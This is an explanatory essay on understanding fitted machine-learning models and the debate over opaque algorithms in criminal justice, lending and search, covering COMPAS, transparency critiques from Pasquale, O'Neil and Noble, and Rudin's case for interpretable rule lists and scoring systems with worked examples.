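# Understanding machine-learned models, and the case against opaque algorithms in high-stakes decisions

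## What it means to understand a model fitted from data

Machine learning is a way of building predictive formulas from past examples instead of writing the rules by hand. To estimate whether a borrower will repay, or whether the police will rearrest a released prisoner, a programmer picks a general form of formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collects records of past cases. The programmer then runs a procedure that sets the parameters so that the formula's outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The result is called a fitted model. Banks score loan applicants with such models, American courts consult them on bail and parole, and internet companies use them to order search results and social media posts.

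Nobody picks the parameters one by one, and in many models nobody can say what a given parameter means. People call a model a black box when they cannot follow how it works. High-stakes decisions are those that can seriously affect someone's liberty, health, income or rights. Whether black boxes should make or influence such decisions depends a good deal on what it would take to understand one, and people on different sides of the argument often mean different things by "understand".

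### Fitting, in a two-input example

A risk assessment tool, for example, estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss court. The Appeal's *risk assessment explained* compares the data behind such a tool to a spreadsheet. Each row is a past case, most columns hold facts such as age and number of prior arrests, and one column holds the outcome to predict, often rearrest within two years.

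Suppose the programmer keeps only two facts, age and number of prior convictions. A linear model gives each person a score:

score = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × convictions

A fixed curve then turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Fitting the model means finding its coefficients, the three b's. A common measure of error, the logistic loss, is −log p for each person whom the police rearrested and −log(1 − p) for everyone else, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. With all three coefficients at zero, everybody gets a probability of 50% and the average loss is 0.69. The fitting procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to each coefficient in the direction that lowers the average loss, and stops when no small adjustment lowers it further.

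Suppose the fitting stops at b₀ = 1.0, b₁ = −0.05 and b₂ = 0.2 (invented figures). A 25-year-old with three convictions scores 1.0 − 1.25 + 0.6 = 0.35, which converts to a 59% chance of rearrest. For a 45-year-old with the same record, the chance is 34%. The coefficients are easy to interpret. One more conviction multiplies the odds of rearrest by about 1.22, and ten more years of age multiply them by about 0.61. Ten years of age therefore offset two and a half convictions in this model. A defendant could check the calculation on a phone and could also object to it.

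Real tools are not obviously much better than this. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear predictor with two features nearly matched COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that uses 137. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) identifies the two features as the ones above, age and number of prior convictions.

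A neural network can be fitted to the same spreadsheet with the same loss. Suppose the two inputs feed 100 units, those feed another 100, and those feed a single output. Each of the 200 units multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network has 10,501 parameters, which the procedure sets by the same kind of nudging. One of them is the weight between unit 17 in the first layer and unit 58 in the second. Age and convictions both act through this weight, so it does not measure the effect of either one. It has no effect at all for any defendant whose inputs leave unit 17 at zero. Doubling unit 17's incoming weights and its constant, while halving all its outgoing weights, would also leave the network's output unchanged, so the size of this weight means nothing on its own.

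Although the network's weights are unreadable, anyone can still see what it does with two inputs by running it for every age from 18 to 80 and every count of convictions from 0 to 40, then printing the 2,583 results as a table. This is impractical with many inputs. With 137 questions, the table would need more than 10^41 entries even if each question had only yes or no for an answer.

Developers are not much better placed than anyone else to understand a fitted model. The philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that they choose the kind of model, the learning procedure and the data, but do not typically decide the resulting parameter values. They usually have those values, yet Zednik observes that they are often the first to ask for further explanation, because they want to show that a system does what it should, or to repair it when it does not.

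### Secrecy, complexity and lack of training

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Often both are true, but either can be true without the other.

According to its maker, Northpointe, COMPAS is a simple model, but outsiders cannot see it. The company condenses the answers to a questionnaire into a few subscales, such as "history of violence", and adds these up with two age variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the published equation for the violence score. Each of its five weights is written only as the letter w, so a reader learns the form of the sum but cannot compute a score. Rudin and colleagues also found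 signs that the real scores do not fall linearly with age, as the documentation implies they should, though only the designers could confirm this. *Psychological AI* is more cautious, stating that outsiders do not know whether COMPAS is a linear regression or some nonlinear combination of its variables.

The task doesn't require this arrangement. Judges use the Public Safety Assessment, sponsored by the Arnold Foundation, before trial. It relies on nine variables, and lecture slides from the Santa Fe Institute describe it as a publicly known, simple linear point system.

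The network with 10,501 weights is the opposite case. Its owner could publish every weight, and readers still couldn't tell why a given defendant came out at 59%. The philosopher Andrés Páez goes further in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, arguing that examining a deep network's training data, all its weights and its whole structure will not explain its specific decisions. That may be too strong as a general claim. Publishing the weights is useful in any case, because outsiders can then run the network on made-up defendants and see how the output changes, which they could not do with only a column of w's.

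*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, adds a third source of opacity to secrecy and complexity, which is most people's lack of training in reading code or statistics. The two-input model above is neither secret nor complicated, but a defendant who doesn't know what an exponential or an odds ratio is will still not follow it. Páez also accepts that fairly simple models are opaque to users without the necessary background. For this reason, *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) drops the yes-or-no question and treats opacity as a continuous scale, on which a model's place depends on who is looking and what that person already knows.

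Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. A court can end secrecy by ordering a company to publish its weights, but this does nothing about complexity, which calls for a simpler model or a method of analysis. People who lack training need other help, such as a plain-language account or an expert on the defendant's side.

### Three senses of transparency

Even when a trained reader has access to the full model, "transparent" can mean several things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes three meanings.

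A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The two-input model easily meets this standard. Simulatability depends on more than size, since a decision tree (a branching series of questions) may have thousands of branches but need only a dozen questions for any one case.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an explanation that makes sense by itself, such as "one more conviction multiplies the odds by 1.22". A model built on anonymous or heavily processed variables is not decomposable, even if it is short, because its inputs have no clear meaning.

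Algorithmic transparency concerns the fitting procedure. One can often prove that the procedure for a linear model will arrive at a single solution, whatever the data, but there is no guarantee that training a deep network, which has many layers, will work on a new problem.

Lipton disputes the common belief that linear models are easier to understand than deep networks, though he agrees that their fitting procedure is. A linear model with thousands of inputs is no more simulatable than a network, and a compact network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree. Linear models also tend to need elaborate hand-made inputs to match a network's performance, while networks work on nearly raw data whose meaning is obvious. In work on clinical records, he and his coauthors found that linear models could approach a network's performance only by giving up decomposability.

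This is a fair objection to treating "linear" as a guarantee that a model is interpretable. It is a much weaker objection to small models with meaningful inputs, which advocates of interpretability usually want in criminal justice. Rudin defines an interpretable model as one constrained in form so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what people know about the domain. Her definition doesn't depend on the model's family either, and she says that no single definition will serve every field.

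One of her examples of a model constrained in this way is a scoring system, which adds a few whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. The fitting procedure minimises the same logistic loss as before, but it requires every coefficient to be a whole number between −10 and 10 and adds a fixed penalty for each nonzero coefficient. The resulting model has five items about age and prior arrests, which a judge can add up by hand. Totals range from −1, meaning an 11.9% risk of arrest within three years of release, to 4, meaning a 95.3% risk.

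A post-hoc explanation leaves the complicated model as it is and uses a separate method, after the fitting, to produce an account of the output, such as a sentence, a highlighted image or a list of similar cases. Such an account should be judged by its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model actually computes. Rudin gives an example of an account that could match most of a model's outputs without being faithful. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history and do not use race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a rule of the form "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could reproduce most of the outputs while describing a calculation the model never made. Lipton also warns that post-hoc accounts can mislead, but he is readier than Rudin to see value in them. He notes that people explain their own decisions in much this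 way, and that human reasoning has none of the three kinds of transparency.

### Who needs to understand what

Zednik builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity as relative to a person and a time. A system is opaque to someone when they do not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Which elements matter depends on the person's role. Zednik takes a list of roles around a bank's loan model from Tomsett and colleagues: the teller who enters the data, the employee who approves or refuses the loan, the applicant, the earlier borrowers whose records were used to fit the model, the developers, and the examiners who check that the bank obeys the law.

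A loan applicant who is refused wants an account of that one decision. As Lipton describes it, the applicant may want to strengthen the next application or contest a false premise behind the refusal. A correct list of the facts that counted, and of what would have changed the result, is more useful for this than a list of ten thousand model weights.

A judge or loan officer has to combine a model's score with everything else in the file, and so needs to know what the score leaves out. Rudin reports that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who does not know this may assume that the score already covers it. Sokol and Flach distinguish functional understanding, such as knowing that flipping a switch lights the bulb, from structural understanding, such as knowing about the circuit. Functional understanding is mostly enough for decision-makers, provided it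 includes the model's limits. Whether seeing how a model works improves their decisions is an empirical question.

Developers need structural understanding because they have to find and fix faults. Regulators care less about any one applicant than about how the model treats groups and whether it breaks discrimination or privacy law. They can learn part of this from an audit, in which outsiders test the model, even when nobody can interpret its parameters.

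Páez complains, following the computer scientist Tim Miller and colleagues, that many researchers build explanatory models for themselves. Nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to acquire a computer scientist's expertise, so an explanation that satisfies the developer may not help the person using the score to understand it.

### The model and the world

All of this concerns what a model computes, not why people reoffend or fall ill. The two are easy to confuse, and Rudin warns that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works rather than how the world works.

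Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu risk from vaccination and other inputs. The coefficient on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. This is probably because frail people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill, so if the model omits frailty, the vaccination coefficient includes some of its effect. Someone can therefore understand how the model uses vaccination to predict risk, yet make the dangerous mistake of concluding from a positive coefficient that vaccines raise the risk of flu.

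Risk scores have the same problem, because the outcome in the data is usually arrest. A person may follow every step from a defendant's age and record to a probability of arrest and still not know how likely the defendant is to commit a crime, because some offenders are never caught and the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

A simple model can also leave it unclear what its score measures. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) includes a test of whether the output of an ordinary logistic regression tracks reoffending more closely than it tracks being under 25. The regression was fitted to the public COMPAS data, with inputs such as sex, age and prior offences. The paper reports that it could not establish the closer link to reoffending, and suggests that this difficulty is not limited to the proprietary COMPAS tool. Its statement of the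 hypothesis is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, so the result needs some caution. Still, reading the regression's coefficients would not have settled the question, even though there were only a handful and none were secret.

### Four views

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what to do, and they hold roughly four positions. Some regard secrecy as the main wrong and want companies and governments to open their systems to the people those systems affect. Rudin and others want high-stakes models that people can understand from the start. Many researchers keep the complex models and try to explain their outputs afterwards. Others hold that tested performance matters more than understanding, as with a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. These groups disagree about values and also about facts. They dispute whether, and where, models that people can follow predict less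 accurately, whether post-hoc explanations are faithful enough to rely on, and whether judges, doctors and moderators decide better when they can see the working. They also dispute how much secrecy keeps errors and biases from being noticed, and what outsiders learn when a company publishes its code.

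## The view that secret scoring is unaccountable power

### The one-way mirror

A bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the borrower will never learn exactly how it was calculated. An employer's software may rate a worker "unreliable" without her knowledge. The law professor Frank Pasquale uses examples like these in *The Black Box Society* (2015). Companies and governments record what people buy, read and search for, and use the records to produce scores, rankings and watch lists, while disclosing as little as they can about their methods. Pasquale compares this to a one-way mirror, and he regards the ability to scrutinise others while escaping scrutiny as one of the most important forms of power. Because he objects to the secrecy, his complaint would apply even if every secret formula were simple arithmetic.

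Pasquale distinguishes three ways to hide a method. Real secrecy is a barrier such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy is a duty of silence, like the one that stops a bank employee from revealing customers' balances. Obfuscation is what a firm uses when secrecy fails, such as answering an investigator's request with 30 million pages of documents. He calls the result opacity and defines it as incomprehensibility that somebody could remedy. This definition excludes a neural network that even its owner cannot understand. In his view, secrecy matters more than complexity at the internet companies. That view was easier to defend in 2015 than it is now that neural networks do much of the ranking.

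The middle of the book covers three industries. In the reputation business, data brokers draw inferences about people from public and private records, and scoring methods that began in credit have spread to hiring and medicine. In search, nobody outside Google can tell whether it ranks sites in good faith or favours its own, such as YouTube. The chapter on search also describes a 2011 dispute that began when Occupy Wall Street's hashtags did not appear in Twitter's trending topics. Activists suspected censorship, and Twitter explained that the list is based on sudden rises in use, not total volume. The explanation was innocent, but users could not have worked it out themselves. In finance, complicated products and secret models hid risks that contributed to the 2008 crisis, and the Federal Reserve then kept key terms of its rescue secret until journalists uncovered its scale in 2011.

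Pasquale's evidence comes mostly from lawsuits, leaks, journalism and government inquiries. It shows that some firms used secrecy to hide wrongdoing, but it can't show how often secret scores are wrong. He admits this about Google, writing that whether its critics or its defenders are right is "anyone's guess" while the algorithms stay secret. His argument is instead about who should bear the burden of proof. He notes that few drivers understand their engines, but they can tell whether the car gets them where they are going. A rejected applicant has no comparable way to check a score.

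He wants independent reviewers to examine important systems soon, and the public to see the records over the following years and decades. He argues that disclosure alone is not enough, because financiers have responded to disclosure rules by making transactions more complicated. When the added complexity brings no real gain in efficiency, he thinks regulators should limit it directly. He also proposes public alternatives to private search and finance companies. He complains that penalties are trivial, citing a record $22.5 million fine that Google earned back in about four hours. He concedes that his reforms would cost money and slow things down. For example, a person needs time to judge whether a website's use of copyrighted material was fair, while software can act on a complaint in milliseconds.

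### Harmful models and racist search results

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who once worked at a hedge fund, treats secrecy as one possible defect of a model. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) she calls a model harmful when it is opaque to the people it scores, operates on a large scale and damages lives. Models of baseball players are a useful contrast because the statistics are public and each new game provides data to correct the predictions.

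One of O'Neil's main cases is Sarah Wysocki, a teacher whom the Washington, D.C. schools fired in 2011 after a model gave her a low score, although her principal and pupils' parents praised her. The model estimated each teacher's effect from changes in pupils' test results. Wysocki suspected that other teachers had inflated her pupils' earlier results, which would make an ordinary year in her class look like a decline, but she could not prove it. O'Neil's evidence consists of cases like this one, chosen to illustrate the problem. They show how opacity can let an error persist, but not what share of large models do damage.

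In 2011 Safiya Noble, a scholar of information science, searched Google for "black girls" and found pornography on the first page. Her book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) builds on this example to argue that search engines reproduce society's prejudices and advertisers' interests while their owners present the results as neutral. She wants search companies to use human editors to remove degrading results, and governments to regulate the companies.

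Such searches are good evidence of what users saw, and Noble could collect them without access to Google's code. But they cannot establish why those results appeared. Possible causes include the ranking formula, the tactics of pornographic sites and the clicks of earlier users. Google had changed the results for "black girls" by the time the book appeared. Noble also claims that searches about "black on white" crime fed the racism of Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015. This is harder to support, because although search results may have led him to racist websites, nobody can say what he would have found or done without them.

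### When an open model should still not decide

O'Neil's test leaves open what to do about a public model that still does large-scale harm. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that some predictions should not drive decisions even when anyone can read the model. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then to make a decision about that individual. A tool that directs police patrols to neighbourhoods falls outside the definition because it makes no decision about a particular person. So does software that applies hand-written welfare rules.

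Wang and colleagues found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight consequential ones closely. They identified seven recurring flaws, which appear below with cases from their study.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without intervention | An accurate forecast does not reveal which action would improve the outcome | A higher bail amount can itself make reoffending more likely |
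| Wrong target | The model predicts a stand-in for what matters | Optum's ImpactPro predicted healthcare costs in place of healthcare needs |
| Mismatched data | The people in the records differ from the people the model scores | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's data |
| Limits to prediction | Much of what happens to a person is not foreseeable | Epic's sepsis tool ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, after Epic had claimed 76% to 83% |
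| Unequal errors | If an outcome is more common in one group, percentages that are right for both groups bring unequal false-alarm rates | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after critics reported racial bias in a similar one |
| No way to contest | Proper appeals would eat up the promised savings | The Dutch state wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often on incorrect data |
| Gaming | People change the inputs without changing what the inputs stand for | Borrowers open retail credit cards to raise their scores |

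A sentencing hearing shows why prediction and intervention come apart. Take the 25-year-old and the 45-year-old from the two-input model, each with three convictions. Suppose a judge has one place on a treatment programme and must send the other defendant to jail for a year. Suppose also that past judges sent half of each kind of defendant to jail and half to treatment, with these invented results:

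| Defendant | Rearrest after jail | Rearrest after treatment | Average, which the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 | 69% | 49% | 59% |
| Aged 45 | 35% | 33% | 34% |

The model's predictions are exactly right on average. A judge who follows them jails the younger defendant, who looks more dangerous, and gives the older one the treatment. Over 100 such pairs, this leads to 69 + 33 = 102 rearrests, while the opposite assignment leads to 49 + 35 = 84. The judge needs to know how much each sentence would change each person's chance of rearrest. The model doesn't contain that number, so publishing its coefficients would not help. Estimating it would take experiments or stronger assumptions, and probably years of waiting for outcomes.

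The score could be more useful to a judge whose only aim was incapacitation, which means keeping likely offenders off the streets during their sentence. Wang and colleagues accept that a predictive tool fits this aim better than it fits rehabilitation. They see this as a further danger, because a court that adopts such a tool may drift towards incapacitation.

Researchers disagree about how far the problem extends. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his coauthors argue that many policy problems resemble the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one does not change the chance of rain, so a forecast is all a person needs. Wang and colleagues reply that they came across no real problem of this kind. Detention before trial seems closer to the umbrella than sentencing does, since a detained defendant cannot miss court, but detention may also lead to the loss of a job and raise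 the defendant's later risk. The worry has spread beyond the original four authors, who all joined some thirty other researchers in a working paper on prediction and decision-making by Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025).

The evidence for all seven flaws is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Wang and colleagues had only partial or circumstantial evidence for more than half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw. They blame this largely on companies disclosing too little, as Pasquale does. They also chose the eight systems for their importance and documentation, so the sample can't show whether predictive tools in general have these flaws. In their 2023 draft, they called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the journal version, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the narrower claim that it fails "on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy,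 fairness and efficiency that developers promise.

They propose shifting the burden of proof. Developers and the agencies that use their tools would have to answer 27 questions about the flaws before deployment, whereas civil society now has to demonstrate harm afterwards. The demand is strictest when a public body imposes a severe burden on someone who has no alternative, as in criminal justice, and much weaker for a travel agency that predicts who might like a holiday.

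Several of the same objections apply to human judges, who also forecast behaviour from imperfect signs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment can be noisy, costly and biased. The case against a tool therefore depends on what would replace it. Wang and colleagues suggest simple models under institutional oversight, fixed eligibility categories, lotteries among qualified applicants, and helping defendants get to court. They doubt that lotteries would suit bail, and accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

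### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies often defend secrecy on property grounds. They argue that if rivals could read a formula and copy it for free, firms would have less incentive to develop better ones. Monsanto fought the release of its pesticide data all the way to the Supreme Court in 1984, and Pasquale argues that rulings in this area discouraged later efforts at disclosure, including investigations of cigarettes. His staged approach partly answers the companies' objection by letting an inspector examine a formula in confidence now and letting the public read it once rivals have little to gain from it.

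Trade secrecy is harder to defend in a courtroom than in a competitive market, because in court it can hide part of the reason someone is imprisoned. Governments often buy scoring tools from private vendors, and the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* describes how this makes it even harder for the public to learn what the state is doing. The secrecy may also protect little innovation, since Dressel and Farid's two-feature model nearly matched COMPAS's accuracy. Disclosure might therefore hurt the vendor's sales while taking little away from the courts.

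The other common defence of secrecy is that people will game any rule they can read. Pasquale accepts this for counter-terrorism, since nobody wants terrorists to know exactly what security agents look for. Rudin argues that a well-designed measure can safely be public, because the only way to game it is to get better at what it measures. If paying debts on time raises a credit score, a borrower who tries to raise the score becomes a better borrower.

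Her reply works when the easiest way to raise the score also improves what the score is supposed to measure. Credit scores meet this condition only partly, because some borrowers collect retail cards to raise their scores. A proposed score for allocating kidneys, which favoured patients who would live longest after a transplant, fell far short of it. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, so the score gave patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, and this contributed to its rejection. Web search is also a hard case, because filling a page with popular keywords is easier than making it useful.

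Rudin's argument is stronger in criminal justice, at least for simple models. Defendants can't fake their age, and they avoid further convictions mostly by not committing further crimes. Questionnaires are easier to manipulate, but secrecy does little to protect them. COMPAS includes a question about whether some people must be "treated roughly", and defendants can guess the better answer without knowing the formula.

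### Seeing a system and holding it to account

Publishing a method can also make decisions worse. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts who must justify themselves to the public may limit themselves to reasons the public can follow, and so give up much of their expertise. This concern is serious for a doctor's or a social worker's judgment, but weaker for a published scoring formula, whose inputs are already a short list of recorded facts. A court could reasonably prefer a tool that uses only inputs its makers are willing to defend in public.

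Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, question the ideal of transparency because seeing inside a system may not be enough to understand or govern it. Developers can see everything in their systems and still not fully understand them. Systems also change, so a disclosure may soon be out of date. Even someone who understands a system may have no power to change it. Google's fine was public, yet it amounted to four hours' revenue.

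This is an objection to requiring only publication. Pasquale asks for more, since he calls transparency an interim step towards intelligibility and wants regulators who can forbid what nobody can explain. The Public Safety Assessment's point system is public, yet in places with little violent reoffending its thresholds for detention led courts to detain too many people. A defendant there could have added up the points by hand and found no mistake. Showing that the thresholds were wrong required local reoffending records, and changing them would require an official with the authority and the will to do it.

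## The view that high-stakes models should be built to be understood

Rudin wants developers to restrict the form of a high-stakes model before they fit it, because disclosing a complex model is not enough to make it readable. People could then read the finished model directly and would not need a separate explanation of it.

### Rudin's argument and her two rules

Rudin calls it a myth that complicated models must predict better on structured data than models people can follow. Structured data means tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. If she is right, courts and lenders gain little or no accuracy by accepting a black box. She also rejects the usual compromise of keeping the black box and adding a post-hoc explanation. An explanation that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong about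 some cases, and its reader can't tell which. This argument applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the model's outputs, because a partial account can leave things out without being wrong.

Long questionnaires like the one for COMPAS also lead to clerical errors. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each answer, the chance of at least one error in 130 answers is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. With five answers it is about 5%. Many of these errors will be harmless, but a defendant can check five answers far more easily than 130.

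Rudin also argues that people improve a model when they can see what it does. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. By interpreting the models' results, the team found faults in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and reprocessed it. The most accurate models at the end used few inputs, all of them meaningful. This is her own account of one project, and nobody repeated the work with black-box models for comparison.

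Rudin's last complaint is that a company can profit from a black-box model without suffering the consequences of the model's mistakes. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google used air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter, whose proprietary model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. She expects the public will never learn why the model was wrong.

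She suggests two possible legal rules. Under the stricter one, nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box when such a model exists could count as false advertising. The weaker rule would allow the black box but require its developer to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Neither rule bans black boxes. One that predicts slightly better would remain legal unless the regulator set a minimum margin, and somebody would have to decide which models count as interpretable and how to measure performance. The duty to report also has a loophole, because a vendor would have an incentive to tune the interpretable rival to its own product badly. Rudin complains that researchers tend to do this with methods that compete with their own, which exaggerates the differences. A regulator would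 therefore want some way to establish how well the best interpretable model can do.

### Rule lists

For one kind of model, such a method exists. A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first rule that fits. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, fitted this list to records from Broward County, Florida:

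1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

Angelino and colleagues found the list about as accurate as COMPAS on the same records. The 25-year-old with three convictions from the two-input model fits none of the first three rules, so the list predicts no rearrest. For a 22-year-old with the same record, it predicts rearrest. It also predicts rearrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. A defence lawyer could object that the law should not treat men and women differently, or that the first rule is too harsh on first offenders, whereas nobody outside Northpointe can object to COMPAS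 so specifically.

The list looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it by minimising this objective:

objective = (share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it reduces the share of errors by more than one percentage point. Take two candidate lists for 1,000 past defendants (invented figures):

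| List | Rules | People misclassified | Objective at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 340 | 0.340 + 0.03 = 0.370 |
| B | 5 | 325 | 0.325 + 0.05 = 0.375 |

List A has the lower total. The two extra rules in list B prevent 15 errors, but they would have to prevent more than 20 to lower the total. At λ = 0.005 the totals would be 0.355 for list A and 0.350 for list B, which would favor list B, so whoever sets λ decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

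Rudin notes that trying every possible rule list could take a laptop until the end of the universe, even with fairly little data. Older programs therefore build rule lists and decision trees greedily, adding whichever condition helps most at the moment without going back to look for a better combination. She says the resulting model may have 200 conditions when one with five would have been as accurate. When a greedy model predicts badly, nobody knows whether the cause is the greedy search or the whole family of models.

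CORELS finds the best list and proves that it is the best. It starts from a set of conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20", and builds lists one rule at a time. A list's opening rules fix the predictions for everyone they apply to, because later rules apply only to the people who are left. Every list with the same opening therefore makes at least the opening's errors and incurs at least the penalty for the opening's rules. Suppose list A is the best so far, with an objective of 0.370, and a different opening of two rules has already misclassified 355 people. Any list that begins this way will have an objective of at least 0.355 + 0.02 = 0.375, so CORELS can discard all of these lists without examining them.

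Other bounds shrink the search further. A rule that catches fewer than ten of the 1,000 people prevents at most nine errors, which is too few to offset its penalty of 0.01. If two openings contain the same rules in a different order, they catch the same people, so CORELS keeps only the more accurate one. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of a reasonable size without this last check. Once CORELS has examined or discarded every list, the best one it has found is the best possible. On data with thousands of people and hundreds of conditions, it usually finds this list in seconds and proves that it is the best within about ten minutes.

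The proof covers only lists built from the chosen conditions, judged on the records used for fitting and at the chosen λ, so it does not guarantee that the list will do best on next year's defendants. It would still help a regulator apply Rudin's stricter rule. If the best possible list is much less accurate than a black box, the vendor can show that the gap comes from the limits of this kind of rule list and not from an incomplete search.

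Angelino and colleagues warn against making policy from these lists, because the lists are not causal and do not account for how harmful different errors are. The objective gives equal weight to wrong predictions of rearrest and of no rearrest, although the first may keep a harmless person in jail and the second may release a dangerous one. A programmer could weight the errors differently, but would then have to state openly how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime.

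Decision trees are also built from conditions, but *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) points out that lists of a given size can express more than trees of the same size, so a list can often be more compact. Even a long model of this general kind can give each person a short reason. Rudin describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one of many conditions, such as having had four or more bad accounts. The refused applicant needs to see only the condition that applied, which is the real reason for the refusal. An applicant who met two conditions would need to see both, since fixing one would still leave the other as a reason to refuse.

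### Scoring systems

Rule lists like this one only give a yes or no, whereas a scoring system gives a level of risk. People built scoring systems by hand long before machine learning. The sociologist Ernest Burgess's 1928 parole model raised a prisoner's predicted risk for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A readable model can be prejudiced, though anyone who reads this one can see the prejudice.

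Rudin's five-item scoring system for reoffending came from a program called RiskSLIM, which chose the items from data. The last column shows the scoring for a 23-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance.

| Item | Points | This person |
|---|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 | 1 |
| Prior arrests at or above a second, higher threshold | 1 | 0 |
| Prior arrests for breaking a local ordinance | 1 | 0 |
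| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 |

A fixed formula converts the total into the risk of arrest within three years of release:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − 1)))

For a score of 2, this is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.368, or 73.1%. The printed card saves the user even this calculation:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
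| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Each point multiplies the estimated odds of arrest by about 2.7. If the same person left prison at 25 instead of 24, the estimated risk would drop from 73.1% to 50.0%, and at 40 it would drop to 26.9%. A person's actual risk doesn't change that much on a birthday. These jumps are a drawback of using so few items and only whole numbers, but a judge can see them and allow for someone who is a week short of 25.

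Such a card can be made by fitting an ordinary model and rounding its coefficients, but Rudin says that rounding does not generally produce accurate models. For example, the two-input model's coefficients of 1.0, −0.05 and 0.2 round to 1, 0 and 0, which gives everybody the same risk. Rescaling the coefficients before rounding would help in this case.

RiskSLIM searches the whole-number cards directly. With 20 possible items, each given a whole number of points from −10 to 10, there are 21^20, or about 3 × 10^26, cards. The logistic loss forms a bowl-shaped surface over the possible coefficients, and the program approximates the bowl with planes. Because the planes lie beneath the bowl, no card can have a lower loss than their lowest point, which is easy to calculate. If a coefficient at that point is a fraction, such as 2.4, the program splits the search into cards with at most 2 points for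 that item and cards with at least 3. If all the coefficients are whole numbers, it adds another plane to make the approximation tighter there. The search can stop when no remaining card could beat the best one found.

This takes a few minutes with a moderate number of items, however many people are in the data. By contrast, one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand, adding, removing and rounding variables.

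### Additive models and the asthma pattern

Points with one or two thresholds suit a count of arrests better than a measurement such as heart rate, for which very low and very high values are both dangerous. An additive model fits a whole curve for each input and adds the curves up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

Here p is the predicted probability, β₀ is a baseline and each f is a curve fitted for one input. The two-input model is the special case in which both curves are straight lines. The philosopher Tim Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, describes a common way to fit the curves. The program fits each curve in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the curves stop changing. Because the model only adds, changing one input has the same effect on the sum whatever the other inputs are, so a reader can plot and study one curve at a time.

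Räz finds that people understand different models in different ways. Someone who knows how a linear model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. Knowing how a decision tree behaves for one group of people doesn't help predict how it behaves for another, so the reader has to understand the whole tree, which is possible only if the tree is small. He concludes that no single mathematical property makes a model interpretable. A law based on Rudin's rules would therefore need a separate standard for each kind of model.

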